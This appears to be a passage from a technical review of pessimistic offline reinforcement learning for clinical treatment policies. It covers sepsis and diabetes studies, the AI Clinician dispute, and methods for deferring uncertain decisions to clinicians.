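Because each value depends on later ones, a gap in the data at a later step also lowers the value of the actions that lead there. In the earlier example, a false value of 0.90 for the severe state made the program choose a risky action over a safer one worth 0.80. If the best treatment in the severe state has a lower bound of 0.35, the risky action is worth at most 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.65, and the program chooses the safer one.

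The guarantee requires Γ to be large enough. With probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small number such as 0.05, the error in r̂ + Ê[V̂(s′)] must be no larger than Γ for every state, action and decision at once. When that holds, the learned policy π̂ satisfies:

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 · E*[Γ₁ + Γ₂ + … + Γ_H]

V is the true value of a policy, π* is the best policy, and H is the number of decisions. E* averages over the courses patients would follow under π*. The possible loss therefore depends only on how well the records cover the best treatments, and even large gaps elsewhere don't affect it.

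Jin and colleagues explain this by separating two causes of poor decisions. The records may contain too little information about the best treatment, or a treatment with few records may look good by chance. Pessimism fixes only the second problem. Suppose one severe patient received an unusual treatment and survived. A program that compares recorded survival rates would choose that treatment, with its 100% survival rate, over one that saved 40 of 100 patients. With a uniform prior, the unusual treatment has an estimated survival of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. Its lower bound at k = 2 is 0.20, compared with about 0.30 for the usual treatment, so a program that compares lower bounds chooses the usual one.

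The size of Γ also matters, because a needlessly large allowance rules out good treatments. A simple formula makes Γ proportional to H/√n, where n is the number of records of that action in that state. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes this as overly pessimistic and recommends an allowance based on how much the outcome varies. Such an allowance includes chance variation but still shrinks as records accumulate, so it avoids the harm that penalizing chance directly can do to severe patients. With 10,000 treated severe patients, an outcome with a standard deviation of 0.49 adds only about 0.005 to a one-standard-error allowance.

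The proof assumes that the next state depends only on the recorded state and the action, so it doesn't cover hidden confounding.

### The rule on the invented records

For a single decision, applying the lower-bound rule is arithmetically the same as subtracting a penalty from the reward. The table gives the lower bounds on survival for severe patients in the invented records.

| Model | k | Untreated | Treated | Recommendation |
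|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimate for each group | 1 | 0.21 | 0.35 | Treat |
| Additive | 1 | 0.355 | 0.351 | Withhold |
| Additive | 2 | 0.300 | 0.302 | Treat |

The rule recommends treatment by a wide margin when it uses separate estimates. With the additive model, it gets the answer right only at k = 2, by a margin of 0.002. The additive model's allowance for untreated patients at k = 2 is 0.11, but its prediction is 0.26 too high, so the guarantee doesn't apply and the recommendation is correct only by luck.

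Even with separate estimates, the allowance can be smaller than the error. At k = 1, the allowance for untreated patients is 0.29, while the error is 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. Covering every survival rate from 0 to 1 would require an allowance of 0.50, and therefore a k of at least 1.73. At k = 2, the lower bound for untreated patients would be negative, so the algorithm sets it to zero.

Treating is the best choice in this decision, and the allowance for treated patients at k = 2 is about 0.10. The guarantee limits the loss in survival rate to twice the best option's allowance, so the chosen option can be at most about 20 percentage points worse than the best one. If withholding treatment had been best, the limit would have been 2 × 0.58 = 1.16, which guarantees nothing because two survival rates can't differ by more than 1.

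### The lowest value in an ensemble

Deep learning programs often replace the standard deviation with an ensemble. Chenreddy and Delage describe a method called SAC-N, which An and colleagues proposed in 2021. It trains N networks to estimate action values and uses the lowest estimate at the next decision as the basis for the current one. Without a term that encourages varied choices, the training target is:

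target = r + γ · min Qᵢ(s′, a′)

where the minimum runs over the N networks.

Increasing the number of networks has roughly the same effect as increasing k. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the lowest of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of ten is 1.5 below, and the lowest of a hundred is 2.5 below. This may be one reason Nguyen and colleagues' results depended so heavily on the number of ensemble members.

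Taking the minimum doesn't help if all the networks give the same wrong value. An and colleagues therefore added a training term that pushes the networks to respond differently to changes in the action. This makes their estimates more likely to differ for unfamiliar actions, but it doesn't measure the size of the true error.

Chenreddy and Delage compared the minimum with their ellipsoids in RiverSwim, a small problem in which a swimmer moves against a current. Scores again run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for a good one. With about ten records per state, the minimum scored 47. An ellipsoid covering all the networks' predictions scored 55, and one covering 90% of them scored 60, probably because it left out the most extreme ones. With a thousand records per state, every method scored 99 or 100.

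Using the minimum doesn't always perform as well as the policy that collected the data. In a second problem, deciding when to replace a worn machine, it scored 84 with about ten records per state, while the data-collecting policy scored 93.

### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, lowers the values of unsupported actions without estimating how uncertain they are. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications*, describe the quantity that training minimises. Apart from a term that controls the distribution μ, it is:

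α · (E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

The last term is the ordinary Bellman error. E_β is the average value of the actions that doctors took, and E_μ is the average value under a distribution μ that favours actions with high current values. Minimising the difference pushes down high values in general and pushes up the values of recorded actions. The weight α sets how strong this effect is.

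The effect is easiest to see in a table with μ held fixed. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

Q(s, a) = target − α · (μ(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1)

where β(a | s) is the share of patients in state s who received action a. Suppose α is 0.1, μ gives a treatment a probability of 25%, and doctors gave it to 5% of patients. The method lowers its value by 0.1 × (5 − 1) = 0.4.

Conservative Q-learning lowers a treatment's value by the same amount whether 5 of 100 patients received it or 5,000 of 100,000. With 5,000 treated patients, we would know the survival rate to within about one percentage point, so a lower bound based on the standard error would hardly change the value. Conservative Q-learning can also lower values too little in a rare state. If only three patients ever reached that state and all received the same treatment, the method counts the treatment as fully supported and may even raise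 its value.

The method should still prevent the failure in the invented records. Training lowers the value of withholding treatment from severe patients as long as μ gives that option any weight, and no record raises the value again because every severe patient was treated.

### Excluding rarely used treatments

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning as a remedy for extrapolation error. For robots, one network learns to generate actions like those in the data, and the program chooses the best of several generated actions after small adjustments. With a fixed list of actions, a simpler version allows an action only if:

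β(a | s) / max β(a′ | s) > τ

The method allows an action in a given state only if its share of the recorded treatments is more than τ times the share of the most common action. With τ = 0.3, if half of the patients received the most common treatment, the method allows only treatments that more than 15% received. The same limit applies to the next action in the Bellman equation, which keeps the false values of excluded actions out of the estimates for earlier states. At τ = 0 the method becomes ordinary Q-learning, and as τ approaches 1 it copies the doctors' most common choice.

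This limit also uses each treatment's share of the patients in a state instead of the number who received it. If three patients reached a rare state and two received one treatment while the third received another, the limit allows both treatments, even though the records contain very little evidence about either.

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), which Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, counts how often each action was recorded in each state. If the count is below a threshold, the learned policy keeps the doctors' probability of choosing that action. The remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Suppose 1,000 patients reached a state and doctors gave treatment A to 70%, B to 27% and C to 3%. With a threshold of 50 records, C keeps its 3%, and whichever of A and B has the higher estimated value gets the other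 97%.

In a rare state where every treatment falls below the threshold, SPIBB follows the doctors. A penalty provides no such fallback when all the treatments are equally uncertain. Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the new policy does at most slightly worse than the old one. But the proof assumes the doctors' true probabilities are known, and a hospital would have to estimate them from the same few records.

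For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues removed state-action pairs that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration, a standard tabular method for solving the Bellman equation, to find the treatments with the best expected 90-day survival, scored from −100 to +100.

With a threshold of five, a worse treatment can still look better by chance. Suppose ten treatments in a state each have five recorded patients and a true survival rate of 40%. The probability that at least one shows four or five survivors is about 60%. The program would then rank that treatment above a well-recorded one that saves half of all patients. Combining a count limit with a lower bound would reduce this problem.

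Any such limit also depends on how the program defines a state. The invented records contain no untreated severe patients, so if mild and severe patients are in separate groups, the limit stops the program from withholding treatment from severe patients. If they are in the same group, the limit allows it, because most patients in that group went untreated.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the AI Clinician and estimated the value of several policies in each, including one that never gave fluids or vasopressors. In most versions, that policy scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) argued in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this result made no clinical sense and indicated a fault in the model or its evaluation.

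Jeter and colleagues couldn't get the original code at the time, so they rebuilt the program from the published description. They used 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III who had all received both drugs, and one-hour blocks instead of four-hour ones. They plotted the recommendations for one patient. For much of hours 20 to 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 millimetres of mercury, but the rebuilt program recommended no treatment.

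They suggested several causes. The evaluation gave most weight to patients whose doctors had chosen the same treatments as the program, so a policy could score well by differing from the doctors in difficult cases. The reward counted only long-term survival, so the program got no direct reward for correcting low blood pressure. Within a four-hour block, a patient's blood pressure could also fall and then recover after a doctor gave a vasopressor. The average might then look normal, as if the patient hadn't needed the drug.

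Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the result for the policy of giving no drugs came from selection bias. That policy can be evaluated only on patients who received neither drug, and those are the healthiest. They argued that the same bias did not explain the AI Clinician's score, because the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressor on average than the doctors gave.

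They also objected that the rebuilt program used different patients and a different model, and that a single patient proves little. The patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with hardly any extra vasopressor, which suggests unusual circumstances. They defended the reward by saying that survival is what matters to patients, and that earlier trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets.

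To show that the program stayed close to normal practice, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often doctors had chosen the treatments it recommended. Doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, and 5% of the time or less in the other 237, almost a third. Five per cent is also a low threshold. Under batch-constrained Q-learning with τ = 0.3, a treatment that doctors chose 5% of the time would be allowed only if they chose every other treatment less than about 17% of the time.

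The reply checks the model's accuracy by comparing mortality in 2.5 million simulated courses of treatment under the doctors' policy (22.47%) with mortality in the records (22.5%). The close match shows that the model reproduces ordinary care, but it is little evidence of the model's accuracy for the treatments that doctors seldom chose, which are the ones in dispute.

The explanation for the zero-drug result is convincing, but if the evaluation can make a policy of no treatment look better than the doctors' decisions, a high score is weak evidence that any policy is safe. The exchange also left the undertreatment question open, since average doses and one patient from a rebuilt program can't show what the AI Clinician recommends for the sickest patients. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that the AI Clinician was far from ready for use as a medical device.

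### Tests on diabetes and sepsis records

Nambiar and colleagues tested conservative Q-learning on 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. At each visit, the program could keep the treatment the same, change the dose or add one of ten kinds of drug. It gained a point if the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, reached the target of 7% or less. It lost two points for an episode of severe low blood sugar and four for a complication or death.

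They compared it with double Q-learning, the type of method Raghu and colleagues had used for sepsis. The last row shows a version trained on records resampled so that every action appeared equally often.

| Policy | Same choice as the doctor | Stepped up treatment when HbA1c was too high | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40.3% | −6.7 |
| Double Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% | −3.1 |
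| Conservative, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% | 3.7 |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% | 5.5 |
| Conservative, resampled | 41.3% | 76.1% | 5.7 |

The ordinary program almost never agreed with the doctors. It followed four prescribing rules, such as not starting metformin in patients with very poor kidney function, in 88% to 94% of the relevant cases, compared with about 99% or more for the conservative version with α = 1. This is good evidence that pessimism keeps a program from making strange and unsafe choices.

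The evidence for better outcomes is weaker, because the values are off-policy estimates and the figure for the doctors varied by 3.5 points between runs. Resampling made the rarest treatment in the diabetes data 776 times as common, but copying the same few patients adds no information. It also makes the program less cautious about the treatments with the least data.

The sepsis test used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. With survival scored as 1 and death as −1, the doctors' treatment had an estimated value of 0.095, the conservative version with α = 1 had 0.175, and the resampled version had 0.210. The most common action in these records was the lowest dose of both drugs, and Nambiar and colleagues warned that a conservative program might therefore treat patients too weakly. Resampling led to more high doses. The paper doesn't report separate results for the most severely ill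 patients.

Pei and colleagues tested a sepsis policy in which a language model proposes treatments and other networks choose among them. They trained the language model to imitate doctors' choices among the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. For each decision, the program draws eight proposals at random from the model. Three networks trained on survival then give two value estimates for each proposal.

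The program sets aside proposals whose two value estimates differ by more than a cut-off. From the rest, it picks the one whose lower estimate is highest. If no proposal passes, it considers all eight. Pei and colleagues describe the difference between the estimates as a rough ranking signal, not a calibrated measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The number of draws limits how far the policy can depart from the doctors' choices. If the language model gives a treatment a 2% probability, the chance that it appears among eight proposals is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. The policy can't choose it more often than that, even if the networks give it the highest value. But a proposal can still lack support in the data, since the language model may generate a treatment that no similar patient received.

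Among 500 patients held out of training, the policy had an estimated value of 0.881, compared with 0.667 for the doctors, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). The policy's estimated value is hard to take at face value because, on this scale, it would imply mortality below 5%, whereas about 15% of these patients died.

The estimate gives extra weight to patients whose recorded treatment matched the new policy, and the weights were so uneven that the effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500. At a second hospital, with 571 patients, the estimated gain was only 0.058, and its interval, from −0.043 to 0.172, included zero.

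Discarding proposals with large disagreements made the estimate steadier but did not clearly improve the policy. Without this step, the estimated value was 1.02, above the maximum possible value of 1. A second evaluation method, which predicts a policy's value with separate networks, gave almost the same result with the step (0.685) as without it (0.678). Replacing the language model with an ordinary network that imitated doctors gave 0.711, so the gain didn't depend on the language model.

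The policy's recommendations are more reassuring. Over the first three decisions, it mostly recommended starting vasopressors in patients with low blood pressure and high lactate, and rarely in stable patients, which is the opposite of the degenerate pattern in the 2017 study. But because the proposals imitate doctors, this may reflect what doctors already do more than anything the program learned from outcomes.

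### Keeping existing practice, good or bad

The main objection to these methods is that they preserve existing practice even where it is poor. In the diabetes records, doctors left treatment unchanged at 51% of visits where HbA1c was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suggest that lack of time or expertise may partly explain this. With α = 1, conservative Q-learning stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors did. In sepsis, Komorowski and colleagues built the AI Clinician because evidence suggested that current use of fluids and vasopressors harms some patients.

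Pessimism can even outweigh the reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 programs, many with deliberately wrong rewards. These rewards were zero everywhere, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On the hopping robot, many of the programs trained with wrong rewards still moved well and stayed upright longer than the policy that had collected the data. A few did better than programs trained with the true reward.

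Li and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic program approximately solves this problem:

maximise V_r̃(π), subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct, and c is 1 for a state-action pair outside the data and 0 for one inside it. The program's solution is therefore the best policy that stays within the data. If every such policy is good, the reward hardly matters. The proof also covers MOPO and MOReL.

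The hopping robot's recordings ended when it fell, so a program could stay within the data only by keeping the robot upright. In another task, every recording had the same length, and programs trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the data came from many different policies, because there were more ways to stay within the data and some of them were bad. Hospital records may lack the helpful bias in the robot's recordings, since a short stay can end in recovery or death.

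A pessimistic program may learn a sensible-looking treatment policy even if its reward is wrong. If doctors treated nearly all severe patients, the program will treat them too. Li and colleagues recommend training a program with wrong rewards as well as the true one, to see how much of its performance comes from the reward. A hospital could do this by swapping the rewards for survival and death. If the recommendations barely changed, the program would have learned mostly from the doctors' habits.

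Li and colleagues also warn that the bias in the data may conflict with what the user wants. A pessimistic program would then behave badly even with the right reward. For example, if every doctor in the records gave too much fluid, no policy that stayed within those records could give the right amount.

Defenders of pessimism can argue that the records don't justify a less cautious policy. Suppose that 40% of severe patients survive with treatment at each of two hospitals, but that without treatment 15% would survive at one and 60% at the other. If both hospitals treat every severe patient, their records look the same, so no program can tell from them which hospital should stop treating these patients. Jin and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In the worst case, no method can improve on their pessimistic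 algorithm by more than factors that grow with the number of features and decisions.

A pessimistic policy can also improve on usual practice where doctors disagree. With a moderate k, the lower-bound rule can still select a rarer treatment whose patients survived more often. A cautious program can therefore learn things from differences between doctors or hospitals that it couldn't learn from uniform practice.

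Where doctors all treat patients the same way, the comparison missing from their records has to come from a trial. The AI Clinician recommended low doses of vasopressor for more patients than doctors usually treated. In their reply to Jeter and colleagues, Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial, published after the AI Clinician, in which starting vasopressors earlier than usual improved the control of shock. The trial compared earlier treatment directly with standard care, but it doesn't validate the program's doses.

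## Flagging poorly covered patients and leaving the decision to clinicians

Penalties and treatment limits change the policy before anyone uses it. A program can also check each patient when a decision is due and withhold its advice if too few records support it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, objects that many studies measure uncertainty without specifying what it should change. Zhao argues that uncertainty should determine whether the program recommends a treatment, defers, collects information, narrows the options or calls in a human.

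### From an uncertainty estimate to a response

The published systems each cover part of this. Put together, they suggest the following procedure for a single decision:

1. Identify the patient's state. If a missing measurement leaves the state unclear and the best treatment depends on it, ask for the measurement, provided the patient can wait.
2. Check how many recorded patients were in that state. If there are too few to judge any treatment, defer, and show the patient's data without ranking the treatments.
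3. Estimate the value of each treatment and its epistemic uncertainty. Mark treatments with too few records as "not assessed" and leave them out of the ranking.
4. If only one treatment remains, report its recorded outcomes, explain that there is nothing to compare it with, and defer.
5. Otherwise, compare the remaining treatments. Recommend one if it is clearly better, and show several if the records can't separate them.

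For mild patients in the invented records, survival with and without treatment differs by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2.5, so the program would show both options. It would defer to clinicians for the very severe state, which has only three patients. For severe patients, it would report that all 100 were treated and 40 survived. It would mark withholding treatment as "not assessed", which is different from advising against it.

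Deferring to the clinician entirely makes sense in a rare state, where any ranking of treatments would be mostly guesswork. But in a common state where clinicians avoid one treatment, it would discard a useful comparison of the others. A single uncertainty score for each patient can't distinguish these cases. In ICU-Sepsis, most treatments in a typical state lack support, so a score averaged over all 25 treatments would make almost every patient look uncertain.

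The value of a test depends on whether its result could change the treatment. Suppose a patient's lactate is unknown and equally likely to be normal or high. If it is normal, survival is 90% with fluids alone and 85% with fluids and a vasopressor. If it is high, survival is 50% and 65%, respectively. Without the test, the best choice is to give both, with an average survival of 75%. With the test, the doctor can choose the better treatment in each case, which raises the average to 77.5%. The test is worth ordering if the delay lowers survival by less than 2.5 percentage points. But the result only shows whether the patient's lactate is normal or high, not how patients would respond to a treatment that nobody has given.

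Doctors also learn about a patient by treating them. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a study of fluid and vasopressor decisions with AI support, found that clinicians often gave a small amount of fluid to see how the patient responded. A program that makes one choice every four hours can't easily represent this, because the doctor may give the trial dose, check the response and change the treatment within those four hours.

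### Marking sepsis treatments as accepted, rejected or unobserved

*Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a display that gives clinicians a range of treatments instead of a single recommendation. The researchers divided 21,189 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III into four-hour blocks and sorted the blocks into 200 states. Five fluid levels and six vasopressor levels gave 30 possible treatments. The reward was 1 for discharge and -1 for death.

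To measure confidence, they resampled the patients 100 times and learned a new set of action values from each sample. The program compares each treatment's 100 values with those of the top-ranked treatment. It rejects a treatment if a statistical test finds its values lower with 99% confidence, after correcting for multiple comparisons. It accepts the others and marks any treatment that never occurred in that state as unobserved. If the top-ranked treatment's value is very uncertain, more alternatives tend to be accepted, which leaves the clinician more discretion.

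The program rejected 69.9% of the choices doctors had made. When Liu and colleagues added a reward for short-term improvement, the share fell to 64.0%.

These rejections are weaker evidence than the 99% figure suggests. The test treats the resamples as independent evidence, so running more of them produces more rejections without adding any patients. Suppose two treatments have estimated survival rates of 0.42 and 0.40, each with a standard error of 0.05. The difference is only about 0.3 of its standard error, so we can't tell from the records which treatment is better. With 100 resamples the test would probably accept both, but with 1,000 it would almost certainly reject the second. Counting the share of resamples in which each treatment has the highest estimated survival rate would avoid this.

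Liu and colleagues concede that the bootstrap can't detect biases or chance patterns in the records. They also found that learned policies tend to undertreat when a state mixes sicker patients with healthier ones, and they redesigned their states to reduce this. Some of the bias toward undertreatment may remain, since a policy of no vasopressors and minimal fluid still scored about as well as the doctors.

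The "unobserved" label is more reliable because it comes directly from the records. But it applies only to treatments that never occurred, so a treatment given once or twice still goes through the test. Extending the label to treatments below a minimum count would fix this.

### Departing from doctors only when the records support it

Sonabend-W, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Expert-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Offline Policy Learning and Evaluation*, let the program choose the treatment but make the doctors' usual choice the default. The program draws many plausible models of how patients respond from a Bayesian posterior. Half of the models vote on the best treatment. The other half estimate the probability that this treatment is no better than the usual one:

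P(Q(s, proposed) ≤ Q(s, usual))

The program adopts the proposed treatment only if this probability is below a limit α, such as 0.05. It works backwards from the last decision, so the value of an early treatment reflects the defaults that will apply later.

With separate uniform priors, a program that compares averages would withhold treatment from severe patients in the invented records. But the probability that withholding is no better than treating is 0.40, far above the 0.05 cutoff, so this method keeps the usual treatment. If the records also included 100 untreated severe patients, 60 of whom had survived, that probability would fall to about 0.002 and this method would withhold treatment.

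How well the test protects patients depends on the model. With a million patients, the additive model from the invented example would give a probability close to 1 that withholding treatment was slightly better, and the test would let the program withhold it. Splitting the sampled models in half doesn't help, because both halves are based on the same patients' data.

Sonabend-W and colleagues applied the method to 12,991 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 1,000 states, 25 treatments and ten four-hour decision periods per patient. They based the reward on the SOFA score. They illustrated the rule with two hand-picked states. In a rarely observed state, the estimates for the proposed and usual treatments overlapped almost completely, so the program kept the usual treatment. In a common state, the estimates were precise enough for the program to depart from the usual treatment at every α they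 tried, from 0.01 to 0.1.

Across all states, the policy hardly departed from the doctors' choices. Sonabend-W and colleagues concluded that they couldn't improve on the doctors with the data they had, and that methods which ignored uncertainty could do much worse. This is a useful result for a safety method, but a hospital would gain little from the policy's advice. The policy also defaults to the most common treatment in the records, which may be wrong for an unusual patient. A clinician at the bedside can consider information that the records leave out.

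### Deferring before the patient deteriorates

Waiting until a patient reaches an unfamiliar state may be too late. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, therefore compare deferring now with deferring at the next step or later. Their program has a fixed treatment policy and decides only when to hand over to the clinician. It defers if:

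P(V_program < V_clinician − c) > τ

V_program is the value of following the program's policy for this step, and V_clinician is the value of letting the clinician decide. Both include the effects of any later deferrals. The penalty c represents the clinician's time, and τ is the highest acceptable probability that the program will do worse. The method estimates this probability by drawing models from a posterior and counting how many give a V_clinician that exceeds V_program by more than c.

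Accounting for later deferrals to clinicians can change the program's earlier decisions. In the earlier example, a false value for the severe state led the program to choose a risky action. A warning shown only in that state would leave the choice unchanged. If the program's calculations assume that clinicians will take over in the severe state, it uses the survival rate they achieve and chooses the safer action.

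Joshi and colleagues tested the method on an invented problem with eight states, a simulator of type 1 diabetes, and the records of 32,960 people with HIV. Higher values are better. The last column shows results for a version of the method that draws only one model and so ignores epistemic uncertainty.

| Test | Program alone | Clinician policy alone | With deferral | Decisions deferred | One model only |
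|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented problem | −1.8 | 5.5 | 8.0 | 51% | 8.0 |
| Diabetes simulator | 13.2 | 34.2 | 36.9 | 40% | 36.7 |
| HIV, second-line therapy | 5.8 | 14.1 | 14.8 | 34% | 9.3 |
| HIV, different subtype | 3.3 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 46% | 6.5 |

Deferral improved on the program alone in every test. Its advantage over the clinician policy was clear in three tests but within the margin of error in the first HIV test. Epistemic uncertainty made little difference in the two simulations but a large difference in the HIV records, which is encouraging for real data, although the HIV values are estimates. No practising doctor took part. The "clinician" was another learned policy in the diabetes test and a recommended therapy in the HIV tests.

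The method also defers for reasons other than missing experience. In one simulated diabetes case, epistemic uncertainty made up only 1% of the total variance at the first deferral. The method deferred because the patient's condition had changed and the policy no longer suited the patient.

Joshi and colleagues' rule requires evidence for deferring to the clinician, so it can fail to defer even when nothing is known about either choice. Suppose each survival rate could be anything from 0 to 1, and deferral carries a penalty of 0.1. The probability that the clinician is better by more than 0.1 is then 0.9² / 2, or about 0.41. With τ at 0.5, that is too low for the program to defer. Sonabend-W and colleagues' rule would keep the usual treatment here, because it requires evidence for departing from the doctors. A hospital using Joshi and colleagues' rule could set τ much lower, or check first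 whether the patient's state has enough records.

### A physiological model and uncertainty near death

Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control of sepsis treatment*, added medical knowledge to a sepsis program. Low blood pressure can mean that too little blood is circulating, which calls for fluids, or that the vessels are too relaxed, which calls for vasopressors. To help tell these apart, a neural network estimates quantities that the monitors don't show, using a standard model of the circulation:

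mean pressure = stroke volume × heart rate × resistance / 60

Stroke volume is the amount of blood pumped with each beat, and resistance is how strongly the vessels oppose its flow. The network learns from the patient's history to find values that reproduce the measured pressures and heart rate.

The program uses MIMIC-III records in one-hour blocks and only nine treatments, so that each treatment has more examples. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Nanayakkara and colleagues trained 25 networks on different resampled data sets and measured how much their predicted distributions of the return differed. They then scored each treatment:

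score = β · value + (1 − β) · clinician probability − λ · uncertainty

Here the values are rescaled to add up to 1 across the nine treatments. The clinician probability is an estimate of how often doctors chose the treatment for similar patients. The program relies on its own values when β is near 1 and imitates doctors when β is near 0. The parameter λ sets the penalty for uncertainty.

The program did not undertreat the sickest patients. It consistently recommended vasopressors in the hours before death, whereas doctors gave them about 40% of the time on average and less often in the last ten hours. This result held for several versions of the training method. In the 2017 study by Raghu and colleagues, the policy recommended lower doses for the most severely ill patients, even though the reward was almost the same.

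The change may come from the hourly decisions, the smaller set of treatments or the physiological model, which Nanayakkara and colleagues didn't test separately. It may also come from another gap in the records, since the training data didn't include decisions by families and doctors to stop intensive treatment. If treatment stopped because the patient was already dying, the records would make a lack of treatment look deadlier than it is.

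Epistemic uncertainty rose as patients approached death and fell as survivors approached discharge. It was also higher for patients unlike most of those in the data. A useful estimate should behave this way. However, the score always ranks one treatment first, so a hospital that wanted the program to defer to clinicians would have to add an uncertainty cut-off. The program would then tend to stop making recommendations as patients deteriorated.

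The advice that remains after deferral would mostly concern patients for whom it makes little difference. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that the treatments had similar values in healthier patients, because a mistake lasting an hour is easy to reverse, but that the values diverged in critical patients. Deferral therefore returns many of the hardest and most urgent decisions to the clinician without making them easier. It still removes a possible source of bad advice, and an early warning could give the clinician time to consult a colleague.

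### Why high risk is different from high uncertainty

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that flags dangerous states and treatments rather than a lack of data. It defines a medical dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The method aims to warn clinicians before a patient reaches a dead-end and to identify treatments that may lead to one.

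One network learns from a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. If its values Q_D were exact, −Q_D(s, a) would be the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care afterwards. A second network gives a reward of 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise, and serves as a check. To limit dangerous treatments, a policy must satisfy:

π(a | s) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

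If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time.

Fatemi and colleagues used data from 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died. They raise a red flag when the first network's value is below −0.25 and the second's is below 0.75. A red flag therefore indicates an estimated risk of death above about 25%, which is far from the certainty that "dead-end" suggests. The limits for a yellow flag are −0.15 and 0.85. To flag a state, they apply these limits to the median value across the 25 treatments, because the highest value is more likely to be an extrapolation error.

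At 24 hours before death, red flags covered more than 12% of the treatments given to test patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. At 48 hours before death, the method identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead-end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. The flags rarely mark survivors, but they miss most of the patients who die. They are also not proof that a different treatment would have saved anyone.

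Some invented patient states show why a hospital needs both risk and uncertainty flags. The mortality estimates use a uniform prior. A state gets a risk flag if its estimated mortality exceeds 25%, and an uncertainty flag if the estimate's standard deviation exceeds 0.10.

| Survivors with the usual treatment | Estimated survival | Standard deviation | Risk flag | Uncertainty flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
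| 950 of 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.01 | No | No |
| 400 of 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.02 | Yes | No |
| 6 of 6 | 0.88 | 0.11 | No | Yes |
| 1 of 6 | 0.25 | 0.14 | Yes | Yes |

In the second state, the patient is in great danger, but the program's data cover the usual treatment well. The program should call for urgent attention, and its treatment advice may still be good. Deferring just because many such patients die would waste that information. In the third state, the patient looks safe, but that estimate is based on only six people, so the program should give little advice about treatment.

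Missing experience can also hide a dangerous treatment from the risk flag. Fatemi and colleagues trained their networks with double Q-learning and no special safeguard for offline data, and they note that overestimated values lead to missed dangers. If the network assigns a high value to withholding treatment from a severe patient, the method won't flag that choice. Checking how many records support the choice would catch the problem. Fatemi and colleagues also caution against using the flags to deny anyone treatment. They had not tested the method at another hospital or asked clinicians to review its warnings.

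### How clinicians respond to displayed uncertainty

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US clinicians with prescribing rights what an AI system should show when it hands over a case. In one scenario the medical evidence didn't favour any option, and in the other the system had seen too few similar cases.

| Preferred display | Evidence favours no option | Too few similar cases |
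|---|---|---|
| Competing options | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| No recommendation, patient data only | 15.3% | 46.9% |

Clinicians clearly distinguished between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, even though the survey didn't use those terms. But fewer than half wanted the system to stay silent when it lacked data. LaRocco and colleagues favour silence because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when it is wrong. A compromise would be to show the recorded outcomes and the number of patients behind them, without naming a preferred treatment. Most respondents worked in one university-affiliated hospital system. The survey also measured what they wanted to see, which may not be what helps them decide.

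Some displays are hard to use. In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of decision support for medical emergencies, some clinicians couldn't tell what to do in response to a label such as "medium risk". *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information if it is too complex or fits poorly into their work, and treat the output as either right or wrong. Clinicians can probably act more easily on "three similar patients, one survived" than on an epistemic variance of 0.04.

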